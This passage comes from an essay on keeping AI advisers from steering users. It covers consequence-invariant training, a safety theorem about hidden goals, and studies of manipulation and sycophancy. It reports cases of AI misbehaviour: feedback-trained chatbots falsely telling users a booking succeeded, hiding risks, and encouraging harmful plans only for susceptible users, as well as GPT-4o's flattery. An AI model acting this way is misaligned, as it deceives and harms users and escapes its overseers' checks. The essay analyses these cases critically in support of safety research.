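Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe. In the extreme case the list is just "yes" and "no", and it is hard to see how either word could persuade someone to release a dangerous machine. The reward must depend on one answer at a time, because otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

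Suppose people consider messages of up to 5 bits safe, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the two oracles could combine to produce a dangerous message. To prevent this, people would have to check and reward the first oracle's half before asking the second, which is impossible if half an answer can't be checked.

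Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers protects people from clever messages but not from performative predictions, which affect the outcomes they predict. If the oracle is asked whether a bank will fail, even the answer "yes" could start a run on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where hearing the oracle's answer doesn't change which answer is best.

The design also limits how much information the oracle can give. A list for the patient could include "take them together", "take them several hours apart" and "call a pharmacist". The second answer might prevent the reaction, but it omits the dose and gives the patient no way to check the advice. And if an interaction requires a precaution that isn't on the list, the oracle can't recommend it.

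### Keeping consequences out of training

Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that an oracle may seek rewards and try to make manipulation unrewarding. Consequence-invariant training is meant to stop the system from developing a stake in the first place. The effects of its deployed answers never influence how developers adjust it. For the Scientist AI's Predictor, this has several practical consequences:

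- Developers fix the training data before training begins.
- They adjust the Predictor to match the probabilities that this data supports, whatever people might do with its answers.
- If they save several versions during training, they choose between them using the fixed data and not results from users.
- They may include later events in the data for a future Predictor, but only as records to explain.

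The Predictor can still learn about consequences. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking it, in effect, "what would be the probability of event Y" if it gave some particular answer. In the bank example, the Predictor should give a 0.1 chance of failure if the newspaper publishes 0.1, and a 0.98 chance if the newspaper publishes 0.98. Both forecasts are correct, and the Predictor gets no credit for getting either one published. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

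The scaffold then has to choose which forecast to publish. Its written rule could favour the safer one, but Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice could instead ignore consequences, for example by taking the forecast furthest from certainty. Here that would be 0.1 rather than 0.98. But if the two accurate forecasts were 0.02 and 0.6, the same rule would publish 0.6 and probably cause a panic, so I would not want a central bank to use it.

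Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance mathematically. The definition uses swaps between possible futures that are equally likely given the past. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its swapped counterpart in the same way.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker on a number line that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The Predictor's forecasts influence which way it moves. Left and right are mirror images, so a Predictor that is itself consequence-invariant must treat them alike. It cannot push the marker towards +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would push it towards −5. But it could still push the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they leave as an open question. They also acknowledge that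 it is difficult to test from a system's behaviour whether its training was consequence-invariant.

The main drawback is that the Predictor can't learn from how well its answers work. If patients keep misunderstanding a warning, developers can rewrite the display or record the misunderstandings for a later Predictor, but they can't reward the current one for being understood. The Predictor also has no drive to resolve uncertainty. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the data equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them rather than seeking an experiment that would decide between them.

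### What the 2026 theorem says

A training method designed to produce a safe system can still produce a dangerous one before training is finished. Bengio and colleagues try to show that this is unlikely.

This definition of danger starts with a harmful event H that people specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if a policy of answering behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a policy of never answering.

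The next step is to sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. The theorem states that, at every stage of training:

Chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's internal numbers are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

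The proof is short. Whichever band training reaches, the chance that the Predictor is dangerous is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. The theorem is therefore only reassuring if C and R really are small. The wider safety argument has four main assumptions:

1. Training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.
2. Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band to begin with.
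3. Training is consequence-invariant, and the scaffold makes its choices by explicit rules that people can audit.
4. The starting assumptions and data are neutral, so nobody has chosen them to bring about some result.

It also assumes that a perfect Predictor, one that exactly matched the probabilities supported by the data, would be safe behind the guardrail. From that assumption, Bengio and colleagues make a simpler fallback argument that as computing power grows, the Predictor approaches the perfect one, so its risk approaches an acceptable level. This argument doesn't require C to be small, but it doesn't show that a Predictor still some way from perfect would be safe.

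The theorem covers only hidden goals and similar coordinated failures in a single Predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, hostile queries, agents that developers build around the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the argument rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

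The theorem also doesn't cover the patient's problem, because a single incomplete answer can cause a dangerous reaction. A Predictor could satisfy the theorem and still miss the second medicine.

### Are dangerous Predictors really rare?

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 initially healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

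They use this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Still, I think the example makes it look easier than it is to show that dangerous Predictors are rare, because errors in a trained network often share a cause. If 1% of Predictors wrongly learned that flattering a distressed person is harmless, each of them might make most of the 10,000 errors at once. The dangerous share would then be close to 1%.

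Bengio and colleagues recognise this possibility. Their more detailed argument compares the few ways of being wrong that would support the harm with the enormous number of ways to be wrong. They note that the advantage this difference gives can disappear if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training error. They reply that broad errors should raise the training error, and that a Predictor trained on enough questions about harm would have to get many of them wrong to support the harm.

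In practice, no one can calculate R or C directly. R is especially hard to calculate because it concerns random networks that are as accurate as trained ones, and these almost never arise by chance. Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would only weakly support it, because the search might have missed them.

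### Could a goal form inside a predictor?

Training might produce a network that pursues goals even if it never rewards the network for consequences, because such a network may predict well. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best fits the data is likely to choose its outputs for their consequences, because systems that do this are more general than collections of simple rules, and generality helps with prediction. Another participant objects that this treats a predictor as an agent trapped in a box, whereas developers normally make one by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating.

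The objection explains why ordinary training doesn't directly reward influence over the future. But it doesn't rule out the third route on Hudson's list, a goal that forms by accident, because two networks can fit past data equally well and still behave differently once people start using them.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have no effect unless it changed the Predictor's answers. To serve a harmful plan, the Predictor would have to keep underestimating harm in a coordinated way, and training penalises such errors. A long plan is also harder to carry out without memory between questions. If the Predictor has to reason through explicit statements, each with its own probability, a false conclusion should also conflict with other statements it produces.

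This seems a good defense against crude deception, but it is weaker against a Predictor that is accurate almost everywhere and wrong only on a few questions that matter. To catch those errors, developers need to know the right answers or find a contradiction. For questions about unprecedented harms, they may have no record to check the answers against.

### Learning from people without copying their aims

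People write to sell, persuade and defend themselves, and a network trained to continue their text may learn to do the same. The Scientist AI's defence against this is the labelling step, which records who claimed what. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that if someone flooded the internet with "the Earth is flat", a model trained on labelled text would mainly learn more about the people who say it.

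The Predictor has to infer which claims are true, because the labels alone don't specify this. Bengio and colleagues expect it to succeed because facts are often the simplest explanation of what people say. If doctors in several countries report the same drug reaction, one real interaction explains all their reports, while a theory without it needs a separate explanation for each.

This is less convincing when the sources share an interest. If nearly everything written about a medicine comes from its manufacturer, "the medicine is safe" and "the manufacturer wants to sell it" may explain the text equally well, so a good Predictor would be uncertain whether the medicine is safe. Bengio and colleagues treat the Predictor's ability to separate facts from claims as an assumption to test. Their proposed tests include asking the same question in different words, checking for contradictions, and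 comparing "X is true" with "someone said X" in subjects where the training data contain few direct measurements.

### Can developers make it work at scale?

Calculating the exact probabilities that the Predictor should match would take far too much computation. Bengio and colleagues' design also requires much more work than adapting an existing language model, because developers would have to label a huge body of text and then train a new network on it.

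Bengio and colleagues reply that labelling adds information and removes none, so in principle a Predictor could learn everything a language model learns from the same text, with a similar network and the same computing power. They call this an engineering requirement and do not claim to have verified it. When the Predictor's estimates are poor, they recommend that it give wider margins of error or no answer. That is sensible for a guardrail, but a medical system that often declines to answer would leave many patients without a warning.

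The experimental evidence so far is thin. Hudson used a simulation, and Armstrong and O'Rourke used fictional companies, to test particular remedies in tiny artificial worlds. The 2026 safety paper proposes experiments but reports none. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said that LawZero was evaluating each component at increasing scales. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero planned to use to train and evaluate core components.

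A cheaper experiment would be to train an existing language model further on labelled text with the new objective, then compare it with the original. Bengio and colleagues suggest this could provide evidence about both safety and reasoning. An improvement would be encouraging, but a failure would be hard to interpret, since the model might have kept behaviours from its original training on human text.

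## When does informing a user become steering the user?

A system that warns a patient because two medicines interact is informing them. It starts steering them if it tries ten versions of the warning on a model of the patient and sends the one that works best, even if every word is true and the patient ends up safer. Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that this distinction tends to disappear when someone tries to write "inform the user" as a program.

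### Informing as an objective

A programmer can't tell a computer to inform a patient without specifying what counts as success. Yudkowsky's example was a program that gives whichever explanation brings the user's beliefs closest to the facts. In symbols, it chooses the message m that maximises:

E [ match( b(m), w ) ]

Here b(m) is what the user will believe after reading m, w is how things really are, and E is the average over whatever the system is unsure about.

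This formula doesn't require m to be true. Suppose the chance of a dangerous reaction is 60%, and the patient always plays down medical warnings. If the system says "60%", the patient will put the chance at about 20%. If it says "this will almost certainly kill you", the patient will put it at 58%. The squared error is 0.16 with the honest figure and 0.0004 with the exaggeration, so a system built to give the patient accurate beliefs would exaggerate.

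The problem gets worse as the system compares more sentences. With only three to choose from, it has little ability to steer the user, but with millions it may find some that work through fear, flattery or repetition, because the formula scores the resulting belief highly however the user came to hold it.

Scoring the outcome as well does not necessarily help. The earlier report of certain death, which drove a patient to suicide, would score well on accuracy, understanding and the patient's request for the cheapest way to get rid of the disease. An honest treatment plan would cost money and might fail. The report is a performative prediction, but more worryingly, a search over possible replies would select it as the best.

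Yudkowsky claimed that attempts to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics usually produce an objective with some unintended way to score well, but did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

### Who judges the summary?

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the second step of Karnofsky's tool, in which the program summarises its calculation for the user. A plan for something as ambitious as ending human suffering might consist of thousands of small actions, such as funding a laboratory, running an algorithm and emailing a politician. Nobody could judge the plan from those actions, so people would depend on the summary. The system therefore needs a rule for what makes a summary good.

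Armstrong argues that a bad summary could satisfy any rule based on how people react to it. Suppose the rule is that people in the future would agree that the summary was good. A plan to lobotomise everyone, summarised as "cure all humans", could satisfy this rule, because the people left afterwards would agree to anything. A rule that ignores people's reactions has to list everything they care about, and a powerful system would sacrifice whatever the list omitted. The rule for summaries therefore has to serve the same purpose as a carefully designed utility function in an agent.

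People can't easily use the tool to improve the rule, either. They could ask it for several summaries and choose the best, but they wouldn't know what plans the summaries described. Training it on toy problems wouldn't guarantee good summaries of plans that affect the whole world. That leaves spot checks, which Armstrong considers better than nothing.

Armstrong adds that a plan only works if people don't abandon it halfway. A tool that ranks plans by their results will therefore favour plans that people won't want to stop, or won't want to stop until it is too late. Even without any wish to be consulted, it will also favour plans that bring people back for more advice, since its advice makes plans work better.

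One commenter pointed out that the same pressure can be useful. If the tool takes into account that its operators will reject a monstrous plan, it ranks that plan lower. This is reassuring only if the operators can recognise a monstrous plan, and a misleading summary would prevent them from doing so.

### Tools that do not model the user

Critics replied at the time that these arguments don't apply to many useful tools. Google Maps, for example, doesn't model the driver's beliefs, so it can't choose a display for its effect on those beliefs. One critic thought Yudkowsky should have shown how the algorithm in Google Maps could pose a threat, since that was Karnofsky's own example. On this view, Yudkowsky had found a danger in a small fraction of possible designs and dismissed them all.

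Others answered that the debate was about AGI, so the safety of a narrow route planner proved little. They also asked how anyone knew the dangerous region was small. If every tool powerful enough to be interesting modeled its users, it wouldn't matter that weaker tools didn't.

Both sides have a point, but the critics' reply applies to more than route planners. A commenter on Armstrong's essay argued that the problem lies in what the tool maximises. However capable the tool is, it chooses its output for the output's consequences if the quantity it maximises depends on how people respond to seeing the plan, but not if that quantity depends only on what the plan would do once carried out. The commenter conceded that a measure that ignores people's responses may be harder to write, because the expected consequences of showing a plan are a natural measure of its value.

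The argument about belief objectives is therefore a strong objection to systems that search over messages and score them by the reader's reaction. It doesn't show that every informative system must work this way. Kaplan's database program corrected its users' false assumptions in the 1970s without scoring what they came to believe.

### Steering with true statements

A system can steer its users without ever saying anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both start by thinking that 30% of defendants are guilty.

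The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires an honest report of whatever comes out. The best investigation for the prosecutor gives one of two results:

- If the defendant is guilty, the result is always "guilty".
- If the defendant is innocent, the result is "guilty" three times in seven and "innocent" four times in seven.

A "guilty" result therefore comes up in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of these defendants really are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

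| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Reveals the whole truth | 30% | 100% |
| Designed by the prosecutor | 60% | 70% |

In the model, the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and updates by the rules of probability. But the verdicts are correct no more often than if the judge had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information.

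The method works because the judge's decision changes only at a threshold. The prosecutor adds innocent defendants to the "guilty" group until only 50% of the group is actually guilty. The "innocent" results lose the prosecutor nothing, since the judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway. The prosecutor controls how often the judge's belief reaches the threshold but can't change its average, which across all cases is still 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%.

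The patient in the earlier example also has a threshold, and separates the medicines once the chance of an interaction exceeds about 1.8%. Suppose 1% of all pairs of medicines interact, and a company sells pillboxes with timers to people who separate theirs. The company could offer a free check that flags every pair that interacts, plus enough harmless pairs that only 1.8% of flagged pairs interact. The check would flag 55% of all pairs. Each flag would honestly report the check's result, and each patient who received one would be right to separate the medicines. With the values used earlier, the average patient would gain nothing from the check, but the company would get 55 times as many potential customers as it would from an accurate check.

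Real systems could rarely calculate the best selection so exactly, because in most practical cases nobody can list all the possible states of the world. This limit comes up when Tadepalli, an economist, applies the model to persuasive AI. But real users are easier to steer than the judge, since they usually don't know how a system decides which facts to show them.

### The dilemma about user models

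A system needs some model of a patient both to find out what the patient doesn't know and to manipulate the patient. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this is a reason to build advanced systems without models of people wherever possible.

Part of their argument is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI models human judgement. If an AI that knows about transport but nothing about human judgement designs a transit system for a new city, and the design looks good to reviewers, it is probably good. If the AI also has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. A higher score may then be weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

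They also worry that a small mistake could turn a system with an accurate model of people into one that uses the model to manipulate them. A bug in a system that knows nothing about people is likely to do less damage.

One sceptic thought this was like telling a police data analyst not to predict which crimes detectives will solve, in case the analyst's program came too close to planning a perfect crime. The comparison is fair for a small statistical model, which cannot act on what it represents, but it is less reassuring about a general system that already writes fluent text to the person it is modelling.

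Kumar and Garrabrant accept that avoiding human models is difficult. Much of what people want from AI concerns people, and even a transit problem contains information about the passengers. A system trained on human writing will learn about people whatever its developers intend. A system with no model of the patient's plans or beliefs is clearly less useful to the patient, because it can only repeat the leaflet.

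A system can reduce the problem without giving up user models altogether if it models the patient's plans and beliefs but doesn't predict how each possible wording would change them. Manipulating the patient requires those predictions, while finding the information gap requires only knowing the plans and beliefs.

A fixed selection rule, such as a checklist with a standard template, doesn't require predicting how the user will react. A stubborn patient and a nervous one would get the same warning. An auditor could test the rule by changing the predicted reaction and checking that the answer stays the same.

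Fixed rules, such as the pillbox company's check, don't remove steering completely, because people write them. A hospital that rewrites its template whenever patients ignore it will also drift towards wording that changes their behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant regard pressure from people revising a system between versions as weaker than pressure from a search inside the system. The pressure from revisions acts once per revision instead of on every answer, and the staff can read each new template before they use it.

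Fixed rules seem clearly worth having for severe drug interactions. They work less well for questions about a divorce or a failing business, because nobody can write out the relevant facts and wordings in advance. A language model has to choose its own words in those cases, and its choices depend on what its developers rewarded.

### What training on approval produces

Companies often train chatbots partly on users' reactions, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested where this could lead by further training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe, on feedback from simulated users.

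In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were thinking of doing something harmful, such as trying a drug, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

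Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users in a therapy setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. When a second model was used to remove bad conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A question like this contains no false statement, so it is harder for a filter to catch.

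The users were simulated, some of them behaved unrealistically, and the models are now old. A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

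OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and people who tried it in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for flattery and went ahead. Asking users whether they liked the answers could not reveal the fault, because the model was telling them what they liked to hear.

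Flattery can also change how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When members of an online forum had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, the models still sided with that person in 51% of cases.

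Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or non-flattering chatbot. After eight turns, those in the flattering group rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In all three of the paper's experiments, participants rated the flattering replies as better and trusted their source more. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

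Later results are more mixed. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with no extra instructions and with instructions to be objective, to flatter mildly or to flatter strongly. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the model was accurate 81.9% of the time when told to be objective, 59.6% with no extra instructions and 8.7% when told to flatter strongly.

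Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others use one for feedback on emails. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the version did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or the quality of their finished emails. They rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users so often. A company could therefore lose some approval by removing flattery, even though it might gain little by adding more.

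A model can flatter users without predicting that praise will please them. It may just produce the kind of text that earned approval during training. The steering can then come from the model and its training process in combination, as with the chatbot retrained to keep its subscribers. Consequence-invariant training would exclude all feedback of this kind. A patient who writes "these are fine together, aren't they?" is safer with a system whose developers never rewarded it for agreeing.

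### An experiment on covert persuasion

These studies show that training can make a model flatter people or mislead simulated users. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a separate question, how far a company could sway real users by quietly instructing its chatbot to argue for something. They tested this with 3,160 people on a chatbot platform they had built.

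Participants used the platform normally for four weeks. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups for another eight:

- One group had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- Another group had an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The remaining group had an ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

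Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards.

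The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. This rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated shift was only 0.068 even among people who received at least one of the intended arguments because of the hidden instructions. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings saw more arguments, but their views did not shift more. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

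Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

This result is reassuring about one kind of steering, but it applies less well to a medical system. The covert chatbot could steer users only when they raised a particular subject, which they seldom did. A patient who asks about a medicine has already raised the subject, and the whole answer concerns it. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to this case. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

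The researchers also kept the covert instructions mild and did not train the models to persuade. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. On the other hand, many Americans have no firm opinion on basic income, so covert arguments about more divisive issues might have even less effect.

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's text, so outsiders could detect it by regularly sending the same questions and comparing the answers. This should catch a company that slants its answers to everyone. It could easily miss a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which behaved badly only towards the 2% of users it had learned to recognise. To catch such a model, auditors would need to pose as a wide range of users, including gullible and dependent ones.

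### Raising what the user did not ask about

A system that mentions things nobody asked about can at least do so openly. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note, drafts instructions under which an AI adviser should not push users towards a decision but may raise a consideration that seems important. If the consideration doesn't answer the user's question, the adviser should make that clear with a phrase such as "One thing that I'll flag separately".

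In one of Forethought's examples, a legislative aide wants to know which of about a dozen health bills a senator should prioritise. The senator cares about passing bills and how they will look to voters. The suggested reply recommends bills on those criteria. It then mentions separately that a pandemic preparedness bill probably won't do well on either, but could matter enormously in another pandemic, and returns to the aide's question. Describing the pandemic bill as a vote-winner to get it onto the list would be steering.

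Under the note, the adviser may also hold views about what is good for society, but should be open about them. In another example, an executive has to divide computing power among several teams. The adviser favours more for safety research and says that its reasoning is based partly on benefits to society, not only on the company's near-term priorities. A system without goals couldn't have such views of its own. It could still follow a published list of subjects to mention, but the views would then belong to whoever wrote the list.

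Labelling an addition helps the user discount it, but it doesn't reveal what the system left out. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knew all about the prosecutor's methods and still convicted 60% of defendants. A user also needs a way to find out how the system selects what to add, such as a published rule or an independent audit.

One of Forethought's norms fits badly with medical warnings. Its note suggests that the adviser should be readier to speak when the stakes are high or the user seems likely to be receptive, and should hold back if the user might find the point preachy or irrelevant. This is reasonable for career advice, but it would make a medical warning depend on a prediction of the patient's reaction, and the patients most likely to dismiss a warning might never receive it. The answer should mention a severe interaction however the patient is likely to react, perhaps after the words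 "separately from your question".

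## Must an answer persuade in order to help?

A correct warning against taking two medicines together may not help a patient, who may not understand it, may not believe it, or may believe it and take both anyway. This is the main reason to think that helping requires persuasion.

A warning does need more than truth to do any good. But whether the extra ingredient is persuasion depends on what the warning lacks.

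### Clarity, credibility and the power to move people

An answer is clear if the reader can tell what it claims. "Concomitant use is contraindicated" is true but useless to many patients, while nearly everyone can follow "Don't take these two together". Designers can test a wording by asking readers to explain it back, and readers can pass this test without believing the warning. On a strict definition, rewriting for clarity is a mild form of steering, because it aims at an effect on the reader. But the intended effect is only that readers know what the answer claims, and they can reject it as easily as before.

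Credibility is whatever gives the reader a reason to believe the answer. It can come from evidence, such as an entry in a drug database, or from an impression, such as a confident tone. Persuasion is worrying when the same technique would work just as well for a false answer. A confident tone would, but a database entry wouldn't, as long as it is real and the patient reads it.

People often already have a motive to act on an answer. The patient already wants to avoid a dangerous reaction, so even a small chance of one is reason enough to separate the medicines. If they understand and believe the warning but take both medicines anyway, they may have a reason, such as needing to sleep before an early shift. Pushing harder would then replace the patient's judgement with the system's. If they forget, they need a reminder, which they could ask for in advance. The remaining people act out of habit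 against their own wishes, and persuasion might help some of them.

### Where medical advice gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary people can get good medical advice from chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might involve. The researchers gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked what care they needed and which conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever the participant would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

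When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot were better at naming conditions than those with one, and about as good at choosing care.

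In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message to the model left out something important. Only seven of those 16 people mentioned further symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people left around half of those mentions out of their final answers.

Persuasion would have been a poor remedy for that second loss, even though it looks like a failure to persuade. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. A more persuasive chatbot would have led them to accept more of the wrong ones too. They needed a better list and some indication of which items mattered.

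Persuasive skill would also have made the models' bad advice more dangerous. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on their own. Bean and colleagues doubt that this guarantees better results with real users, and their test with simulated patients supports that doubt. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results for each scenario showed no relationship to those of real people.

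*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that doctors make up for patients' incomplete accounts by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases. The clarifying questions discussed earlier serve the same purpose. The paper also cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which the system directed more than half of emergencies to care within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. If the system were more persuasive, more patients like these would follow its advice and stay at home.

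### Facts without a sales pitch

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of plain information than the causes of a headache, which few people have strong feelings about. Many researchers have thought that people believe conspiracy theories for reasons that evidence can't affect. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with an AI could substantially weaken such beliefs, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The AI was trying to persuade people, so it was unclear whether the facts or the persuasion weakened their beliefs.

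Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, took the original conversation apart. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The average was 81.8. They then discussed it with GPT-4 and rated it again. Different groups had different versions of the conversation:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
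|---|---|
| The AI argues against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI has instructions to be as brief as it can while persuading | 13.8 |
| People know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

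Only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the original. Without facts, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. The informing version contained about as much factual rebuttal as the original but much less rapport-building, and it was not measurably less effective. People whose belief fell mostly gave facts and logic as the reason.

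In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message written for the individual lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic. So most of the benefit didn't depend on the AI answering objections or wearing people down.

The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so informing might be somewhat less effective than persuading. More importantly, the informing version was still instructed to provide counterarguments, so the model dropped the rhetoric but still chose facts that counted against the theory. The result is good evidence that rhetoric adds little to relevant facts. It is weaker evidence about a system with no preferred conclusion, although an even-handed choice of facts about a false theory would look much the same.

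### The same method can spread falsehoods

If facts persuade people, false claims that look like facts may persuade them too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The difference in size was not statistically significant. People rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it. Standard GPT-4o had almost the same effects.

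Truth did have some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

The researchers then instructed the AI to use only accurate arguments. Its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them hardly changed, at 11.0. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts.

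This is encouraging for an honest medical system, which would lose almost nothing by giving up false claims. But 4.6 points is still more than zero, and the model could mislead people with true statements, much as the prosecutor did, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

### More claims, more persuasion, less accuracy

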